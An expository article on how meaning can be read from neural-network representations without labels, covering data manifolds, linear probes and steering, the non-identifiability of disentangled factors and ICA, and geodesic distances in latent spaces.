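# Finding meaning in learned representations without ground-truth labels

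## What are representations, manifolds, coordinates and labels?

A learned representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a trained neural network computes for an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a scientific measurement. The term also refers to the space of all such vectors. Training determines the numbers, and nobody chooses what each one stands for, so a person usually learns nothing from reading them. The arrangement of the vectors is more informative, because similar inputs tend to have vectors that are close together, and a gradual change in the input tends to trace a smooth path. Researchers try to use this arrangement to find properties a person would recognise, such as the size of an object, the topic of a text or the type of a cell. Often somebody has recorded those properties for some of the inputs, and the records serve as a guide. The task is harder when there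 are no such records.

### How a network turns inputs into vectors

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes in a vector, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers (the weights), applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. A grey-scale image of 64 by 64 pixels enters as 4,096 brightness values. Several layers later it may have become 512 numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular spot in the picture. An activation is the vector a layer produces for one input. Training adjusts the weights until the network does some task well, and the activations take whatever form helps with that task.

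An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input from a shorter vector. An encoder f turns the input x into this vector, z = f(x), a decoder g turns z back into an approximation of x, and training reduces the difference between x and g(f(x)). Because z cannot hold everything in x, the encoder tends to keep whatever accounts for most of the variation in the data. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives an example in which z has only three numbers, which determine the output picture. These numbers are the picture's latent coordinates, and the space they span is the latent space.

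Nothing in a plain autoencoder's training makes it fill its latent space evenly, so a point picked at random may decode into meaningless output. The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) instead outputs a small cloud of possible codes for each input, given by a centre and a spread. An extra term in the training objective pulls these clouds towards one simple distribution, usually a bell curve around zero. The decoder can then turn a random point from that distribution into a plausible new example.

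Current image generators build on such autoencoders in two stages. *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (2026) describes both stages and gives the code sizes. In the first stage, an autoencoder learns to compress pictures into codes. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 turns a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, into a code of 16,384 numbers, 1/48 as many. The codes in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are four times as large. In the second stage, another network, called a diffusion model, learns to turn random noise into codes by removing the noise a little at a time. The decoder then turns the finished code into a picture. Before about 2020, the leading generators were mostly generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network turns a random vector directly into an image and a second network is trained to distinguish these images from real ones.

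A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one vector per token per layer. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven such models, whose vectors contain from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers. It studies GPT-OSS-20b most closely and counts 25 layers in that model, so a 100-token prompt produces 2,500 vectors. Researchers often use "activations" to mean the residual stream, the vector that each layer receives, modifies and passes to the next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as long lists of numbers that people cannot easily decode.

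### The data manifold

A 64-by-64 image with randomly coloured pixels almost always looks like static. Pictures of things occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists general assumptions that make learning possible, one of which is that real data concentrate near regions with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. Such a region is called the data manifold. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does to somebody standing on it.

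The test set dSprites consists of 64-by-64 images of a square, an ellipse and a heart, all drawn by a program that varied their scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) describes the images of each shape as a four-dimensional surface inside a space of 4,096 dimensions. Scale and each position have a minimum and a maximum, while orientation returns to its starting point after a full turn.

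Properties like these four are called factors of variation. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives pose, content, the location of objects and lighting as examples for natural photographs. A representation is disentangled if each coordinate follows one factor. The factors in dSprites are known because the program that drew the pictures used them. For natural photographs, any list of factors is an assumption about how the pictures came to differ, and sensible people could write different lists.

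A network maps the data manifold into its representation space, bending it but ideally keeping it in one piece. A property that varies between two extremes then becomes a curve, and a circular property becomes a loop. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) points out that this curve or loop, though one-dimensional, may twist through many dimensions.

### Thirty-six photographs on a turntable

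Suppose someone photographs a mug on a turntable 36 times, turning it 10 degrees between shots. A network converts each photograph into a vector of 512 numbers. The person then shuffles the files and loses the record of each file's angle.

An analyst can still measure the distance between every pair of vectors. If the network has learned a good representation, each photograph's vector has two close neighbours, and linking neighbours forms a closed loop through all 36. Structure means which points lie close together, which form clusters, and which follow one another in sequence. The analyst learns from structure alone that the photographs vary along one circular property.

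The coordinates are the 512 numbers themselves, and they are far less helpful. In the tidiest case the loop is a perfect circle, and the vector for angle θ is

z(θ) = c + r (u cos θ + v sin θ)

where c is the centre, r the radius, and u and v are two perpendicular directions of length one somewhere in the 512-dimensional space. Each coordinate is then a mixture of a sine and a cosine that rises and falls once per turn. None of them equals θ. None could, in fact, even on a crumpled loop: a number that changes smoothly along a closed path must come back to its starting value, so it passes through the values in between at least twice. Train the network again from a different random start and u and v will probably point elsewhere. All 512 numbers change while the loop stays a loop.

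McCoy and colleagues make the same point with pairs of letters. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA becomes the vector [3, 1], which anyone can read. Rotating, stretching and shifting the whole space makes the numbers unreadable, although the points keep their geometric arrangement. Another network can easily undo this change, but a person can't do so by looking at the numbers.

Meaning is how a person would describe the difference between two points, such as "the mug has made a quarter turn clockwise". The loop does not contain this, because no point on it is marked as zero and neither direction is marked as clockwise. Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025) observe in *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* that choosing another default pose, or going round the circle the other way, can leave the set of points unchanged. With 36 photographs, there are 36 places to put zero and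 two directions to count in, so there are 72 ways to assign angles around the loop, and all of them fit the distances equally well. A couple of labelled photographs would show which one is correct.

The evidence doesn't even establish that the object turned. Beaudett and colleagues also kept their objects still, moved a lamp around them in a circle and compared the resulting sets of images. For some objects, the curve from the moving lamp had a saddle shape much like the one from the turning object. So the analyst's shuffled vectors could come from a mug that rotates or from a light that circles it. Looking at the photographs would answer the question, but only because people already know what mugs and lamps look like, and there are no such photographs for activations from the middle of a language model.

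Real turntable data are messier than this example. In *LocaLeJEPA*, Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026) trained networks without labels to turn photographs into 512-number vectors, using a standard collection of 100 objects, each photographed at 72 poses 5 degrees apart. To check for a loop, they joined all points closer together than some threshold and slowly raised the threshold. A loop appears once neighbours connect all the way round, and disappears once the links bridge the hole in the middle. The wider the range of thresholds over which it lasts, the more convincing it is. Measured in units of the typical distance between two photographs of the object, this range was 0.387 in the raw pixels for the median object, but at most 0.196 in the networks' vectors, across both training methods and all runs. Evenly spaced points on a perfect circle would give about 1.16, so the loop was already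 far from round in the pixels, and encoding weakened it further.

Pictures of loops can also be misleading. *Transport based embeddings with topological guarantees* (2026) discusses images of an object on a turntable, reduced to three dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the points spread most. The resulting curve crosses itself, so a test detects two loops, although the object turned only once.

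The shape of the curve also depends on the object. Beaudett and colleagues rendered computer models at 500 poses around a circle and mapped the images into eight dimensions, preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. The images of a chair formed a single loop. A car looks much the same from front and back, so its images followed nearly the same path twice in one turn, and opposite poses landed side by side. For prisms with 100 or 1,000 sides, which are almost cylinders, the curve shrank and was lost in noise. The structure comes from differences between images, so a rotation that changes no pixels, such as turning a plain mug without a handle, leaves no trace in the mapped points.

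Clusters need the same care as loops. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, examined an image generator trained on photographs without their category labels and found that, halfway through the network, a photograph's nearest neighbours tend to belong to its own category. This grouping is structure that arose without labels, but the category names came from the people who had sorted the photographs. Bengio and colleagues suggest that clusters and named categories may often match because people named clumps that already existed in the world. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular cluster matches a named category.

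### Labels, probes and steering

A ground-truth label is a recorded value of a factor or category, supplied from outside the model and taken as correct. For the mug, it would be the reading on the turntable's dial when the photo was taken. The label includes conventions that the loop lacks, because the dial's maker chose where zero is and which way the numbers increase.

The standard tool for connecting labels to a representation is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced as a way to study the layers of a network one by one. A researcher leaves the network unchanged, collects activations h for inputs with known labels, and fits a very simple classifier to them. The classifier computes a weighted sum w · h + b and answers yes if the sum is above a cut-off and no if it is below. The weights w form a direction in the representation,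 and the probe measures how far along it each activation lies. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the inputs were true and false statements. With some preprocessing, a probe on layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B could tell unambiguous truths from falsehoods in a test set with 94% accuracy. This shows that the information is easy to read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

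On the ideal turntable, two probes recover the angle exactly, because u · (z − c) / r equals cos θ and v · (z − c) / r equals sin θ. The representation already contained the angle, spread over hundreds of coordinates, and the researcher uses the labels to find u and v.

Steering changes a representation in order to change the model's output. The researcher adds a vector to an activation, so that h becomes h + αd, where d is the direction and α scales it, then runs the remaining layers on the result without changing the weights. In an image model, a step along a suitable direction turns a black-and-white picture into an almost identical one in colour. For language models, a common recipe described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) takes two groups of examples, such as prompts paired with contrasting answers, averages the activations of each group and uses the difference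 between the averages as d. Researchers have found directions of this kind for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), though they do not work dependably. Adding the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, because the outcome also depends on the starting activation and on the later layers.

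Both tools, in these standard forms, start from examples that someone has already sorted or labeled: photographs with known angles, statements marked true or false, prompts in contrasting pairs. Without those labels, only the vectors, the distances between them and the network that produced them remain. A method such as the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, can still propose directions, but it does not name them. How far can one get from structure to meaning without labels?

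## Why does unlabelled data not fix the coordinates?

The 36 shuffled photographs left 72 ways to assign angles, and taking more photographs without reading the dial would not have shown which was right. The same problem is worse for the coordinates of a representation, because infinitely many sets of axes usually fit the data equally well. In most of them, every coordinate mixes several factors.

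### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with coins. If the only unknown is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. But suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is zero or more. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a spread of 2 gives heads exactly as often as a mean of 10 with a spread of 20. Neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can determine μ and σ separately, because the model produces the same distribution of tosses for every pair with the same ratio.

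Strict identifiability is often unnecessary, so researchers usually ask whether a model is identifiable up to a set of harmless changes. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) calls this set an "allowable ambiguity class". Reordering the coordinates is harmless, but mixing them is not, because the representation is then no longer disentangled.

### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose a program draws discs and picks the size and brightness of each disc independently, both from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1). Call the two factors z₁ and z₂. Their joint density is

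p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is perfectly round. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

A disc at (1, 1), one unit larger and one unit brighter than average, moves to (1.41, 0). The new coordinates are also independent and standard normal, so a decoder that turns (w₁, w₂) back into (z₁, z₂) before drawing produces the same discs with the same frequencies. An analyst who has only the pictures cannot tell whether the program stored size and brightness, or "large and bright" and "small and bright". The same is true for any other angle of rotation.

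Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the problem to factor analysis, where statisticians have known it for decades as factor rotation, and say that VAEs and GANs also have it because they usually start from normally distributed latent variables. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give an example with faces. Rotating an ideal code changes its first coordinate from the angle of the head (a) to 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h, where s is skin brightness and h is hair length.

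### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that non-normal factors are not enough to identify the axes either. For any two or more independent factors with joint density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d), there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for every i and j almost everywhere. Changing any single factor therefore changes every coordinate of f(z). Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) completely entangled.

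Their proof is a recipe for building f. For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, it works like this for the point (0.84, 0.84):

1. Replace each factor by the standard normal value with the same percentile. The 84th percentile of a standard normal distribution is 1, so the point becomes (1, 1).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (1.41, 0).
3. Turn both values back into percentiles, which gives (0.92, 0.50).

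If only the first factor drops, from 0.84 to 0.50, the same steps give (0, 1), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76), so both new coordinates change. Yet the new coordinates are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, like the old ones. For factors with other distributions, the recipe first converts each factor to its percentile and reverses this at the end. Any rotation that mixes all the coordinates works, and there are infinitely many.

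The theorem rules out a method that recovers the true factors of every possible data source from unlabelled samples alone. Suppose a method returns a representation that is disentangled with respect to z. Another source with factors f(z) could have produced the same samples with the same probabilities, and the representation is entangled with respect to f(z). The method receives the same input in both cases, however many samples it gets, so it must be wrong in one of them.

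A method can still succeed on particular data, but only if it favours some solutions over others and the data come from a source that matches this bias. Locatello and colleagues say that their theorem does not make the task hopeless in practice. The theorem covers only independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. The function f preserves the distribution of the factors but not their geometry. In the example, it stretches the unit square in some places and squeezes it in others, so an assumption about geometry can exclude it.

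A very similar result, twenty years older, comes from independent component analysis (ICA), the task of recovering independent hidden factors from observed mixtures of them. In nonlinear ICA, the observations are x = f(s), where s holds the independent factors and f is any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this problem has a huge number of solutions, using a construction that Darmois had published in the early 1950s. For example, given the heights and weights of a population, one component can be height and the other can be each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is evenly spread between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height. Starting instead from weight, or from any smooth mixture of the two, gives a different pair of independent components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes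 the consequence as absurd, because if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as a component, even the brightness of one pixel in an image.

*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) lists some respects in which the later theorem goes further. The theorem allows for noise in the observations and for pictures with many more dimensions than there are factors, and it shows that the rival factors are completely entangled, not just different. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, that the 1999 paper also proposed an identifiable version, which required strongly restricting the nonlinearity. Much of the later work has looked for milder restrictions.

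### More than 12,000 models

A theorem about arbitrary data doesn't show how real methods behave on real data sets, so Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods experimentally, all variants of the VAE. The best known, the β-VAE, puts a larger weight on the term that pulls the codes towards a bell curve. Others penalise statistical dependence between the coordinates. They trained each method at six strengths of its weight or penalty, with 50 random seeds for each strength, on seven data sets of simple images such as dSprites. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten latent coordinates.

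They then scored every model with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require the true factors. One holds a single factor fixed across 64 images while the others vary, finds the coordinate that changes least, and tests whether this coordinate reveals which factor was fixed.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which nobody can sensibly choose in advance. Because of the seed, runs with a bad setting often outscored runs with a good one.

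That would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues checked several quantities that need no labels, including reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. They also chose a method and strength on one data set with labels and used them elsewhere. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as a model picked at random, always with a new seed.

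| Where the settings were used | Same measure | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| On the same data set | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| On another data set | 59.3% | 54.9% |

The bottom row applies to somebody with a new, unlabelled data set, who does only a little better than a coin flip. The experiment was limited to toy-like images and one architecture, and a wider search over strengths might have helped some methods. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* also raises the idea of preferring models that come out similar when retrained, which the experiment did not settle.

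### Assumptions that restore the axes

Linear ICA can recover the axes from unlabelled data if x = As, where A is an invertible matrix and the factors in s are independent, with at most one of them normally distributed. Two factors spread evenly over a square show why non-normal factors help. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, where a point with an extreme value on one axis must have a middling value on the other. The new coordinates are therefore no longer independent, and this dependence is detectable in the data without labels.

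Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities. With two factors, already rescaled so that only a rotation by some angle θ remains unknown, it comes down to one line. Let L₁ and L₂ be the logarithms of the two factors' densities. If the rotated coordinates y₁ and y₂ are also independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. Working out that derivative gives

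sin θ cos θ (L₂″(s₂) − L₁″(s₁)) = 0

for all values of s₁ and s₂. Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the axes or flips their signs, or L₁″ and L₂″ are the same constant. In that case both log-densities are quadratic, which makes both factors normal. So the round cloud of the disc example is the only case in which the rotation stays hidden.

A sum of independent variables tends to have a distribution closer to normal than the variables themselves, so an algorithm can recover the original factors by searching for weighted sums of the observed values whose distributions are as far from normal as possible. Engineers use this method to separate signals when several sensors have each recorded a different mixture of them.

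Images, however, are not linear mixtures, because moving a square across the frame does not add a fixed picture to the previous one. In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) replace linearity with local isometry, meaning that a small step in the factors changes the image by a step of the same size. The condition is J(z)ᵀJ(z) = I at every z, where J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the factors. A white square on a black background meets this condition, up to a constant, because moving it slightly to the right turns a thin strip of pixels white on one side and an equal strip black on the other, wherever the square is.

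Isometry rules out any function f in the theorem that stretches or squeezes, leaving only shifts, reflections and rotations. The rotation can then be determined if the factors are not normally distributed. Horan and colleagues therefore combine two older algorithms. The first finds each image's nearest neighbours, fits a flat patch to each neighbourhood and joins the patches into one map, which matches the true factors up to a linear transformation. The second, linear ICA, then finds the axes. They proved that with unlimited data this method recovers the factors, provided that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, and that the images satisfy local isometry. For the isometry to hold, each factor may first need its own rescaling.

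Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of realistic images generated by StyleGAN2, each with 3,000 images and two factors, such as the pose and fur colour of a cat. The method succeeded on all eight sets. On one set of cat images, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder designed to learn compact codes. But they had drawn the factors evenly from a range, so the factors were guaranteed not to be normally distributed, and 3,000 images is a dense sample for two factors. They warn that noise can mislead methods of this type when the sampling is sparser.

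Isometry may also not suit the factors people care about. If the square varies in size as well as position, the same sideways step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one. Horan and colleagues note that every data manifold has some set of coordinates that is nearly isometric, but those coordinates need not be size and position.

### Why variational autoencoders often line up anyway

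A VAE assumes neither a linear decoder nor non-normal factors, and it pulls its codes towards a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Rolínek and colleagues proved that rotating the latent space does not change the ideal form of the VAE's training objective. In practice, a VAE's coordinates often follow recognisable factors, even though by that argument it should be no better than chance at finding the axes.

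The explanation is that the encoder gives each input's cloud of codes one spread per coordinate, so the cloud can stretch along the coordinate axes but never diagonally. People probably adopted this restriction because it makes the computation easier, hence the "by accident" in the paper's title, but it breaks the rotational symmetry. Training penalizes small spreads, and noise in an influential coordinate damages the output more than noise in a minor one. The loss is therefore lowest when the influential coordinates have small spreads and the others are noisier.

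Rolínek and colleagues work this out for a decoder that turns (x, y) into (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). If the noise has variances σₓ² and σᵧ², the expected squared error in the output is

(4² + 3² + 5²)σₓ² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σᵧ² = 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

If we fix the total precision by setting σₓ²σᵧ² = 1, the smallest possible error is 2√150, or about 24.5. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the outputs unchanged when there is no noise, but the two weights become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4. Both coordinates now have a large effect on the output, so neither can be encoded imprecisely without adding much error. In general, the error is lowest when the coordinates change the output in perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues proved that this also holds at each point of a curved decoder, under a simplified objective that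 closely matches the real one for most of training.

They also removed the restriction so that the clouds could tilt. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score of a β-VAE fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since tilting the clouds was the only change to the method. A score of 0.33 out of 1 is modest, though, and it varied a lot between runs, which fits the large effect of the seed in Locatello and colleagues' experiment. The mechanism also picks out perpendicular effects of unequal strength rather than independent factors. If two factors have equally strong perpendicular effects, rotating them does not worsen the training objective, so training does not push a VAE to separate them.

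### Results from 2025 and 2026

What VAEs do by accident can also be a deliberate assumption. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define factors as things that change the data in perpendicular directions:

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 whenever i ≠ j

This condition is weaker than isometry because the steps may differ in length. It provably makes the factors identifiable, up to order and a rescaling of each one, if the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed. A version of this result also holds for dependent factors if every combination of factor values can occur. Both proofs also require a technical condition, roughly that any interaction between factors already shows up when one varies them one at a time.

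The requirement that every value of one factor can occur with every value of the other can determine which factors are recovered. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by x and y or by distance and angle from a fixed point. In either description, the two coordinates move the ball in perpendicular directions. On a rectangular field, every x can occur with every y, but the largest possible distance depends on the angle, so only x and y meet the requirement. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, distance and angle would meet it instead. The recovered factors therefore depend on the range of the data as well as on how the data arise. Some natural pairs of factors, such as age and height in photographs of children, don't meet the requirement, because no photograph will show a one-year-old who is 170 centimetres tall.

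Earlier results were more limited. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proved identifiability for maps that preserve all angles, but had only partial results for the wider class of maps whose factors have perpendicular effects. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still describes nonlinear identifiability as something that must be restored "with extra structure", most often an additional observed variable such as a time index. It notes that a condition from 2021 excludes Darmois's solutions without such a variable, but that nobody knows whether this condition is sufficient by itself. The added conditions in Simon and colleagues' theorems are therefore important, but they are hard to check on data whose factors are unknown.

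Other recent work relaxes the assumptions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) relies on properties of the process that generates the data, so its results hold for a wide range of factor distributions. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* shows that one can still approximately recover independent factors when the generating process is only close to a local isometry.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims about a representation. It is statistically identifiable if training again gives the same result up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if the result also matches the factors that generated the data. Agreement between runs is evidence only for statistical identifiability, since every run could learn the same wrong axes. Nelson and colleagues proved that for many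 kinds of network, two ideally trained copies have nearly the same internal vectors up to a rotation, reflection or shift, as long as the later layers don't distort distances much. In theory, ICA can then remove most of the remaining ambiguity. In practice, between two copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, ICA achieved only 25% of the improvement that the best rigid alignment gave over reordering coordinates. It achieved nearly 60% for image models trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture.

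Getting from repeatable coordinates to correct ones requires stronger assumptions: independent, non-normal factors, perfect reconstruction, and a generating process that roughly preserves distances. On four standard image collections, applying ICA to the codes of plain autoencoders raised the average score for how well each coordinate captures only one factor from 0.39 to 0.65, above the β-VAE's 0.59. On the one collection of real photographs, which show a robot arm, the same method scored 0.44, below another VAE variant's 0.51. The best models for every method were chosen using labels, so these scores show what is possible rather than what a researcher without labels would get.

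In a test closer to real use, Nelson and colleagues used microscope images of cells to detect whether a gene had been disrupted, in batches that the classifier had not seen. They took the vectors from a large pretrained model, rescaled them and rotated them with ICA. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy for the gene MTOR rose from 0.663 to 0.705. Rescaling alone gave 0.690, and rescaling with a random rotation gave 0.679. The ICA axes did best for all six genes, though they added at most 0.025 to rescaling alone. The comparison with a random rotation shows that this gain comes from the choice of axes.

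### Order, sign, scale and names

Even when every assumption holds, the data don't determine the order, sign or scale of the factors. If size and brightness explain the discs, then so do brightness and size, or brightness and smallness. Multiplying a factor by 3 also changes nothing if the decoder divides it by 3. Hyvärinen and colleagues call these indeterminacies trivial. In the nonlinear case, a factor can be rescaled by any strictly increasing function, so equal steps along a coordinate need not mean equal steps in the factor. Four factors have 4! × 2⁴ = 384 combinations of order and sign, and ten have about 3.7 billion. As Nelson and colleagues remark, there is no reasonable way to decide whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or right to left.

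This is much better than arbitrary mixtures because each coordinate now follows one property. But the output is still a set of unnamed columns of numbers. Horan and colleagues could tell that their method had recovered the pose and fur colour of cats because they had generated the images themselves and knew what each direction changed. With an unfamiliar data set, someone would have to sort the images by their values in a column and work out what changes.

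## What can be read from a representation without labels?

Many questions about data do not depend on the axes of the representation. A biologist who trains a model on cells usually wants to know which cell types resemble each other, which requires reliable distances between codes but no particular set of coordinates. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) show that these distances are unreliable. They trained a model from scratch more than once on gene activity in brain cells. The clusters looked similar each time, but the distances between them changed, so a single run could not show which types were closely related.

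Syrota and colleagues accept that unlabelled data don't fix the coordinates of the latent space, but they prove that equally good models agree on distances measured along the data manifold instead of straight through that space.

### Distances along the surface

A decoder f turns each code z into a data point f(z), and these outputs form a surface M, the model's version of the data manifold. Two models that fit the data equally well may give the same photograph different codes, but their decoders produce the same surface. Each latent space is then a coordinate chart of M, just as latitude and longitude or a national grid can chart the same country. The length of a path along M is the same in every chart, even though the coordinates of its points differ.

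To find the length of a path through latent space, one decodes the path and measures the result in data space. A small step dz changes the output by J(z) dz, where J(z) is again the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the code. The squared length of the step is therefore

dzᵀ G(z) dz, with G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

Geometers call G the pullback metric, because it brings the ruler of the data space back into the latent space. Horan and colleagues had to assume that this matrix is the identity everywhere. Here it can vary from place to place, and one computes it from the decoder. Adding up the steps along a path γ(s), with s running from 0 to 1, gives the length

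L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √(γ′(s)ᵀ G(γ(s)) γ′(s)) ds

The geodesic distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path that joins them.

Suppose the data lie on an arc of a circle with radius 1. One model stores each point's angle t in radians and decodes it to (cos t, sin t). Another stores the positive number w = √t and decodes it to (cos w², sin w²). The table compares the same two points in both models' coordinates.

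| | Chart t | Chart w |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of the points | 0.25 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Gap between the coordinates | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Pullback metric G | 1 | 4w² |
| Length along the arc | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the second chart, the output moves 2w times as fast as w, and integrating 2w from 0.5 to 1 gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The two coordinates also give different midpoints. The midpoint in t is the angle 0.625, but the midpoint in w is 0.75, which corresponds to the angle 0.5625. Measured along the arc, the midpoint is at the angle 0.625 in both charts.

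The theorem applies to smooth decoders under four assumptions:

- The latent space is closed and bounded.
- The decoder is injective, meaning that two different codes never produce the same output.
- J(z) has full column rank, so a small step in any latent direction changes the output.
- All the decoders under comparison produce the same surface M.

The arc example would break the third assumption at w = 0, where the output briefly stops moving, so w has to stay positive.

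The proof translates between the two latent spaces. Call the decoders f_a and f_b. A code z from the first model becomes a code for the second if one decodes it with f_a and then inverts f_b:

A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z))

Decoding the translated code gives f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z), the same data point. A path and its translation therefore decode to the same curve on M, so both have the length of that curve. Since every path in one latent space corresponds to an equally long path in the other, the shortest paths are equally long too. The translation also preserves angles, areas, volumes and curvature.

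Straight-line distances between codes have no such guarantee. Syrota and colleagues proved that they are identifiable only if M is flat, meaning that small pieces of it can be laid on a plane without stretching. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube is flat in this sense, but the surface of a ball isn't, which is why every flat map of the Earth gets some distances wrong. Flatness isn't sufficient, though. The arc is flat, since any curve can be straightened without stretching, yet t and w still give different distances. The decoders must also be restricted so that their charts differ only by shifts, rotations and reflections.

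### A test with 30 models

Two training runs never learn exactly the same surface, so the theorem does not guarantee that their distances will match. Syrota and colleagues therefore trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 random pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean.

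They did this for two image collections. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used three of the ten digits, two latent coordinates and a decoder that is injective by design. For CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, they used an ordinary VAE with 64 coordinates, which might not be injective. Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances on both, with t-statistics of −8.64 for MNIST and −22.33 for CelebA. (The paper prints p-values of 1.00, which look like failures, but only because its null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less.)

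Stability alone doesn't make a distance useful, however. Syrota and colleagues point out that a rule placing any two different points at a distance of 1 would be perfectly stable and nearly useless. The pixel distance between two photographs doesn't vary between models either, since it involves no model. The experiment shows that geodesic distances are more repeatable, but not that they better match human judgments of similarity. On CelebA, the images along a geodesic looked much like those along a straight line between the same codes. For evidence of usefulness, Syrota and colleagues cite earlier work on proteins in which distances along the surface recovered evolutionary structure that straight-line distances missed.

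### Choosing the ruler

Someone must still choose how to measure the difference between two data points. In the arc example, suppose the vertical coordinate is a length, and one laboratory records it in units half as large, which doubles its values. The stretches from t = 0.25 to t = 1 and from t = 1 to t = 1.75 used to be equally long, but their lengths are now 1.28 and 0.83. Charts t and w still give the same lengths as each other. The theorem guarantees agreement between models that measure difference in the same way, but it doesn't determine which way is right.

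Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, which makes the choice easier, and that stating the choice makes an analysis more transparent. This argument is more convincing for laboratory measurements than for photographs. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) notes that pixel distances match human perception poorly and react strongly to changes too small for people to see. Measuring distances between the internal vectors of an ordinary image classifier doesn't solve this, because small perturbations can fool the classifier too. A classifier also has no decoder to map its vectors back to the data, so the analyst must choose where to measure. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) considers the scores that a classifier assigns to its categories and a late layer of the network, which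 can give different distances.

Diffusion models and normalizing flows (generators built from invertible steps) meet the requirement of an injective decoder, but VAEs in general don't. Even a simple loop can violate it. If a model stores the angle of the mug on the turntable as one number from 0 to 360, then 0 and 360 decode to the same photograph.

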